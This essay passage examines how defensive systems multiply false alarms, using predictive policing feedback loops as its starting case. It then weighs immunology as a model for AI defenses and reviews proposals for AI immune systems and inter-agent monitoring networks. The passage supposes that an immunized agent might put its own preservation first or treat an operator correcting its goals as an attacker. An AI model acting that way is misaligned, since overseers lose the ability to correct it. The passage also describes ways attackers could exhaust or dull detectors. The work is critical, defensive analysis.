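False alarms can also multiply without an attacker. If a defensive system monitors some people more closely, it will find more to report about them, and those reports then seem to justify monitoring them even more closely.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this with a simple model. A town has two districts, A and B, with the same crime rate, and one police officer. An urn contains balls marked A or B, which stand for the crimes on record. Each day:

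1. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer patrols the district marked on it.
2. If the officer discovers a crime, which happens at the same rate in both districts, the urn gets one more ball for that district.

The table shows one possible run that starts with one ball for each district. It leaves out days without a discovery, because they change nothing.

| Discovery | District patrolled | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
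|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | B | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | A | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 5 | A | 5 | 2 | 71% |

After five discoveries, A appears from police records to have much more crime than B, and more patrols won't correct the mistake. The share of patrols that go to A eventually settles down, but from this start it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so there is an even chance that one district will end up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. With more balls at the start, the final share tends to stay close to the initial one, so the model preserves whatever bias was in the old records.

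If crime rates differ even slightly, say 10 percent in one district and 11 percent in the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with the higher rate. Including residents' crime reports helps because they do not depend on where the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues ran the model with estimates of drug use in two districts of Oakland, California, where a fair division would have sent 57 percent of patrols to the first. Using only the officer's discoveries, the model sent every patrol there. By the paper's formula, giving residents' reports equal weight lowers that share to about 60 percent, but only if residents report crime equally well in both districts.

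The mathematics also holds when the discoveries are not real crimes. If a faulty detector flagged 1 percent of innocent people in both districts, the false alarms would accumulate just as unevenly. Police face recognition could produce a loop of this kind if a false match led to an arrest, the arrest added a photograph to the database, and the photograph produced more false matches.

### Correcting for how often each place was searched

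Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a share of each place's discoveries equal to its share of police visits. Suppose that over 1,000 days the officer visits A 900 times and B 100 times, and discovers a crime on one visit in ten. That gives 90 discoveries in A and 10 in B. The police then discard 90 percent of A's discoveries and 10 percent of B's, which leaves 9 in each, so the record correctly shows equal crime.

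A related method keeps every discovery but divides each district's total by its share of the visits, which gives 90/0.9 and 10/0.1, or 100 for each. With either method, the estimate for B depends on only ten discoveries and could easily be wrong by a third or more. If the officer never visits B, neither method can estimate its total.

In simulations, the correction brought the urn close to the true crime rates. It also helped PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and elsewhere used, although PredPol's predictions still fluctuated a lot. But the correction assumes that discoveries per visit reflect each district's true crime rate. If officers search more people per visit in A, or a detector makes more mistakes about its residents, counting visits will not remove the bias. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may fail when recorded crime does not follow real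 crime.

### Stopping false alarms from multiplying

An operator can break the loop by keeping alarms out of the training data until someone has confirmed the threat with evidence that did not come from the detector. The operator should also record how each confirmed case was found, because correcting for uneven searching requires knowing who was searched and how often.

Confirmed cases still come mostly from the places the system already watches, so the operator should also examine some cases at random. A bank that reviews 1,000 payments a week could choose 100 at random and use only those to compare groups of customers. Random checks cannot settle small differences, because reliably telling a rate of 10 percent from one of 11 percent takes about 15,000 checks in each group. But 1,000 checks in each would measure both rates to within about 2 percentage points, enough to show that neither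 group deserves nine times as much attention. The checks should be unobtrusive, such as reading a payment record, because most of the people they affect will be innocent.

A cap on automated actions limits the damage from a fault or an attack before anyone discovers it. If a bank's filter normally freezes about 100 accounts a day, the bank could let it freeze 150 and then require human approval. If a faulty rule flagged 50,000 customers, the filter would automatically freeze only 150 accounts. But a thief could use up the cap by provoking 150 false alarms in the morning, then steal in the afternoon. The bank can make this harder by giving each detection rule its own cap. It can also ask customers to confirm payments once a cap is reached, so that later cases still get some protection.

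The defense should also stop acting automatically when flags rise suddenly among people or requests that the operator knows to be harmless. A rise in total flags is a poor trigger, because a real attack can cause one too, and the attacker might want the defense switched off. Suppose an AI company sends its classifier the same 10,000 harmless requests every hour, and the classifier normally flags about five. Twenty flags in an hour would almost never happen by chance, and no outside attack on the company's users could explain them. The company could then restore an earlier version of the classifier while people look for the cause.

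A website could likewise request its own pages every few minutes from outside its network. This would catch an allergy attack on a future page soon after the page appeared, whereas checking the signature once beforehand could not catch it.

Fixed tests would miss an attack on one person, because the text that triggers the refusals is only in that person's requests. The company would need to watch for users whose refusals jump from almost none to almost all, especially if their questions cover unrelated subjects. Zhang and colleagues advise users who see many failures to inspect their own software by hand. The company should tell these users that the refusals are unusual, since someone who has just installed a new tool may assume it always works this badly.

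## How far immunology is a sound guide

Immune systems and machine defenses fail in similar ways, but whether a remedy that works in one will work in the other depends on how alike their problems are.

### The case for the comparison

Immune systems and defensive AI systems both face threats that nobody can list in advance. Both also learn from incomplete examples. A T cell leaves the thymus having met fewer than half of the body's peptides, and a fraud filter can't be trained on what its customers will do next year. Both must also act before a threat is confirmed, because an infection or a computer worm can multiply faster than anyone can investigate it.

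These conditions rule out the simplest designs. A list of known threats misses new ones, a list of trusted people leaves out harmless people it doesn't include, and waiting for certainty lets the damage spread. A workable defense has to generalize from its examples and limit the harm when it generalizes wrongly. Immune systems have done both for hundreds of millions of years, so it makes sense to study how they do it.

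This is a good argument for taking ideas from immunology, but it does not show that any particular idea will work in a machine. Computer scientists who copied negative selection produced a method no more accurate than ordinary statistics.

### What immunologists mean by "self"

The first computer immune systems borrowed Burnet's distinction between self and non-self, but immunologists do not agree on what the self is. In *The Biological Notion of Self and Non-self*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physician and philosopher Alfred Tauber repeats Matzinger's list of at least six definitions, including everything the genome encodes, everything under the skin, and the peptides that cells display to T cells. A transplanted kidney is always foreign by the first definition but becomes part of the self by the second once the surgeon closes the wound.

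A bank trying to block fraud has the same difficulty. It could exempt everyone with an account, but that would let through a thief using a stolen one. If it instead exempted payments that resemble earlier ones, it would risk blocking an honest customer on a first trip abroad.

Tauber describes four ideas of the self that have shaped immunology. The last column gives a loose parallel for each.

| Idea of the self | In the body | In a threat classifier |
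|---|---|---|
| Implicit (Ehrlich) | The self already exists, and immunity defends it | The operator supplies a list of whom to protect |
| Given (Burnet) | Early selection of immune cells defines the self | The classifier learns from one set of examples before release |
| Emergent (Metchnikoff) | Immune activity keeps redefining the organism throughout life | The classifier keeps updating its record of normal behavior |
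| Absent (Jerne) | The immune system responds to disturbances in its own network | The classifier flags disruption and has no record of whom to protect |

In the 1880s, Ilya Metchnikoff studied cells that eat microbes and debris. In 1974, Niels Jerne proposed that antibodies form a network by recognizing one another, but immunologists have mostly abandoned that mechanism. Burnet's distinction between self and nonself still has defenders, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Immunology* (2016), and remains a common way of talking about immunity. Immunology therefore gives designers no agreed answer about which kind of self to build.

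The dispute has nevertheless shown that healthy immune systems react to the body all the time. For example, macrophages in the spleen digest red blood cells after about 120 days in circulation, when they recognize changes on the cells' surface. Tauber would reserve the word "autoimmunity" for disease. Similarly, a bank has to examine honest payments to find dishonest ones, so it should count the reactions that hurt honest customers rather than try to prevent every reaction to them.

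### Immunity as managing inflammation

Cohen and Efroni (2019) argue in *The Immune System Computes the State of the Body* that the immune system's common task is to manage inflammation, the process by which the body fights infections and heals injuries. Immune cells gather signals about the state of a tissue and together produce a response that may destroy, repair or tolerate what is there.

In this account, cells also respond to what their neighbors are doing and recruit "bystander" cells that do not recognize the original target. The body needs these recruits because a T cell takes about 10 hours to divide, so a single cell would have only about 150 descendants after three days.

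Cohen and Efroni also propose that self-reactive cells serve a purpose. In their account, early contact with the body's own molecules leaves healthy people with a shared set of self-reactive receptors and antibodies, a "Wellness Profile" that guides later immune responses. This is still a hypothesis, and they suggest experiments to test it.

A threat classifier built this way would judge the condition of a whole system and choose among several responses. On a hospital network, it might restore a file, isolate one computer or do nothing, depending on how well the other machines were working. This is consistent with the argument for mild responses, but harm to a small group could go unnoticed if the system as a whole looked healthy.

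Copying the bystander cells would be risky too, because one mistaken detector could set off many others that had detected nothing themselves.

### Responding to sudden change

Pradeu, who helped write the critique of the danger model, favors the discontinuity theory, explained in *Immunology and individuality* (Pradeu, 2019). Under this theory, the immune system attacks when the molecules it encounters change suddenly, and tolerates molecules that persist or appear slowly, even if they are foreign. The table compares this with Burnet's theory and adds a rough parallel from banking.

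| Change | Example in the body | Self and non-self | Discontinuity | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, from inside | Some uncontrolled bodily changes | Tolerate | Attack | A longtime customer moves abroad |
| Slow or none, from inside | Normal functioning | Tolerate | Tolerate | A customer's usual shopping |
| Slow or none, from outside | Gut microbes acquired early, chronic viruses | Attack | Tolerate | A thief takes a little each month |
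| Sudden, from outside | Invading microbes, most transplants | Attack | Attack | A thief empties an account |

Pradeu's theory explains the third row better than Burnet's does, since people live with gut microbes and some chronic viruses. Its account of the first row is weaker. Puberty and pregnancy change the body greatly without normally provoking a destructive attack, and Pradeu's prediction covers such changes only "when uncontrolled." That prediction is hard to test unless someone can say beforehand which changes are uncontrolled. Pradeu accepts that experiments may lead immunologists to revise or abandon the theory.

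*The immune system as a regulator of normal physiology* links the theory to Weber's law, under which a change is noticeable only if it is large compared with what was there before. A fraud filter could use the same principle by flagging any account whose weekly spending rises by more than 50 percent. But a thief who started at $100 a week and took 10 percent more each week would be taking over $1,000 a week after 25 weeks without triggering the filter, while an honest customer who paid for a funeral would trigger it. People's spending often changes suddenly when they move, divorce or fall ill, which is when a frozen account can hurt them most.

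*Dynamical model and geometric insights in the discontinuity theory of immunity* mathematically models T cells, regulatory T cells and the proteins they use to communicate. The simulated immune system distinguished sharply between fast-growing and slow-growing infections, but under some conditions a slow-growing threat weakened the system's response to a fast-growing one. An attacker might copy this effect by generating a steady stream of failed logins for months, so that a later burst looked less unusual. A sudden change in an account's activity is a good reason to look more closely at it, but a poor reason to freeze the account without other evidence.

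### Cells do not have rights

The body can tolerate killing some healthy cells by mistake. Its cells carry nearly the same genes and pass them on only through eggs or sperm, so evolution favors sacrificing some cells when this helps the body survive and reproduce. People are separate individuals, with rights that limit what a defense may do to them for the benefit of others.

The cost rule for setting thresholds doesn't account for these rights. Suppose a gun detector prevents one shooting but causes police to point guns at 50 innocent students. The total might favor the detector, but each of the 50 could still reasonably object that someone should have checked the picture first. A school district therefore also needs rules about what may happen to any one student, such as a ban on arrests based on an alarm alone.

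Evolution has also left a lot of autoimmune disease in place. In 2023 Nathalie Conrad and colleagues found at least one of 19 autoimmune diseases in the health records of about 10 percent of 22 million people in Britain. In 2025 Aaron Abend and colleagues estimated the American figure at 4.6 percent, or about 15 million people. Differences in the records and in the diseases counted probably explain much of the gap.

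Natural selection depends on how many descendants people leave, so it acts only weakly against a disease that usually begins after they have had children. Some genes that raise the risk of autoimmunity may also have helped people's ancestors survive infections. The body's balance between false positives and misses is therefore no guide to the balance people should accept from a defensive AI system.

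These percentages count patients, each with a whole immune system that has gone wrong, so they are not comparable to a classifier's false-positive rate. They are more like the share of banks whose fraud filters have been treating their own customers as fraudsters for years, and a regulator would not accept a share of 5 percent.

### Attackers who plan

Microbes evade the immune system through mutation and natural selection, but human attackers can plan. They can read a company's published rules, practice on a copy of its software, or break in and wait. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular defenses. It recommends competitions in which people try to defeat real AI models and their safeguards. Such competitions should also reward anyone who can make a defense block an innocent user.

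Variation between people also gives humans a protection that many machines lack. MHC molecules differ greatly from person to person, so a microbe that hides well from one person's T cells may be detected by another's. When a company runs an identical classifier for every customer, an attacker who finds a way past it can use the same method against all of them.

### Who counts as protected

Deciding whom a machine defense protects is a political choice. Tauber reviews critics who argue that social divisions, such as the one between citizens and foreigners, shaped immunology's ideas about self and other. Some feminist critics add that what is foreign is not necessarily dangerous. Whether or not these arguments are right about biology, the vocabulary can mislead designers. If a bank's engineers call its customers "self," everyone else becomes "non-self," and it may seem that the system is supposed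 to attack them.

People outside the protected population, unlike bacteria, also have a claim not to be wrongly harmed. They include a visitor to a school and a stranger sending money to a bank's customer. Even in war, the law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians of either side. An operator should measure false positives among everyone the defense can act against. A bank that studied only its own customers might never notice that it was blocking honest payments from other people.

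### Three proposals for AI immune systems

*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an immune system inside an AI agent's reasoning to stop attacks such as planting false memories. The self in this design is the agent's goals and internal integrity. The paper calls its defensive rules and small changes to the model "vaccines," and a "thymus simulator" tests each one on harmless agent behavior. A vaccine passes only if it blocks less than a set share of that behavior, typically 1 to 5 percent, and leaves the agent's reasoning about as consistent as before.

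This limit does guard against false positives, but it is loose. Suppose a task requires 50 harmless actions and a vaccine blocks each with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others. The agent would complete the task without a block only 61 percent of the time. If the probability were 5 percent, that would fall to 8 percent.

The design also protects the agent rather than the people around it, so it could misclassify an operator correcting the agent's goals as an attacker hijacking them. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an immunized agent with poor values might put its own preservation before human welfare, and they treat good values as a separate requirement. They have not run large-scale tests, and they leave open who is responsible when the defense wrongly blocks something.

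In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) take design principles from immunology and cybersecurity for detecting misaligned AI, or AI that departs from what people want. Where the immune system distinguishes self from non-self, they would look for unusual behavior or unusual activity inside a model. The self is then whatever is normal for the model, which may not be good, so a model that had always flattered its users would look normal.

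They recommend turning down detectors that are too sensitive, but give no method for identifying them and no target for false positives. They also recognize that using more detectors can produce more false alarms. For example, if five independent detectors each flag 1 percent of harmless cases and any one can raise an alarm, the system flags 4.9 percent of harmless cases.

A more useful principle in the paper is to check a model with different methods from those used to train it, since similar methods may miss the same faults. The paper reports no experiment of its own, but it cites an audit in which a team combined several methods to discover a model's hidden objectives. That audit is evidence about catching threats rather than avoiding false alarms.

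Hiroshi Yamakawa and colleagues have a much larger plan, in which AI systems across society would monitor one another. *AI Immune System (AIS)*, from the ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, describes a network that would detect and neutralize dangerous agents within 15 to 30 seconds. Its response would escalate from dialogue to restriction, then isolation, then human judgment, so the network could isolate a harmless agent before any person reviewed the case. People would make the decisions at first, but the plan calls for nearly full autonomy between 2032 and 2035.

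In this plan, the immunological "self" corresponds to behavior that counts as cooperative, and the standards for judging it would eventually emerge from interactions among AI systems and people. *Emergent Machine Ethics* proposes research on how this could happen. ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now* states that there is no guarantee people would find the resulting standards acceptable. This is a serious weakness because the network would also act against people who use AI to cause catastrophes, and it could classify people as threats using standards that people never accepted.

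The project argues that people react too slowly and that AI systems learn to get around human standards. The first point is a good reason to let machines temporarily contain a fast-moving threat, but not to let them decide what counts as a threat. The second point shows that human standards need better tests, but an AI system could also learn to evade standards that emerged among machines. The project also argues that deceiving many monitors at once is far harder than deceiving one, but this is true only if the monitors make different mistakes.

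*AI Immune System* (2026), by the ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, announced the first test, a competition in April and May 2026. Participants built programs to find harmful statements in conversations between AI agents. The organizers labeled coordination that benefits everyone as harmless, which makes the task a fairer test of false positives. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) lists distinguishing such cooperation from harmful collusion as one of the field's open challenges. But the competition covered only detection, so even a perfect score would not show what happens to people who depend on an agent that the network wrongly isolates.

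| Proposal | What it treats as self | Protection against false positives | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | An agent's goals and integrity | A limit on harmless actions blocked | No large-scale tests |
| Reis and La Cava | A model's normal behavior and internal activity | Turning down oversensitive detectors | None of its own |
| ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter | Cooperative behavior | Gradual escalation, with human decisions at first | A competition on detection |

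In all three proposals, the "self" is an AI system or its behavior, so a low rate of "autoimmunity" would not show that people were safe from the defense. Someone would have to measure that separately.

### Where the safeguards came from

Some safeguards for machines come directly from ideas in immunology, including negative selection and the search for danger signals. The design documents for Slips, an intrusion detector, also draw on immunology when they require each response to have a condition that ends it. Somayaji and Forrest's pH had no reliable ending condition, so the delays it imposed could become permanent.

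Researchers have also copied immune privilege. *Artificial Immune Privileged Sites as an Enhancement to Immuno-Computing Paradigm* (2011) describes a robot that guards a red ball and enters an "immune privilege mode" for maintenance when shown a blue block. Presumably, a thief could also trigger this mode by showing the robot a blue block.

Statisticians and engineers developed other safeguards without help from immunology. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 why a majority of independent voters can be more reliable than one, long before anyone studied quorums of T cells. Air forces used IFF in the Second World War, four decades before Kärre's experiments on missing self. Setting thresholds by the harm each kind of error causes, sampling small groups separately and releasing updates in stages also rest on their own evidence, so they would be worth using even if the immune system did nothing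 similar.

A third group has no real immune counterpart. A cell can carry a mark that restrains an attack, but it can't appeal, ask for a reason or receive compensation. The body also has no equivalent of published error rates that outsiders can inspect. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* includes whistleblowing among the human institutions that could be adapted for AI. Protection for whistleblowers might have helped in Britain, where police chiefs knew about the bias in their face recognition software for more than a year before the public did. A designer who copied only the immune system would leave out all these safeguards, which are the main help available to someone the defense has already harmed.
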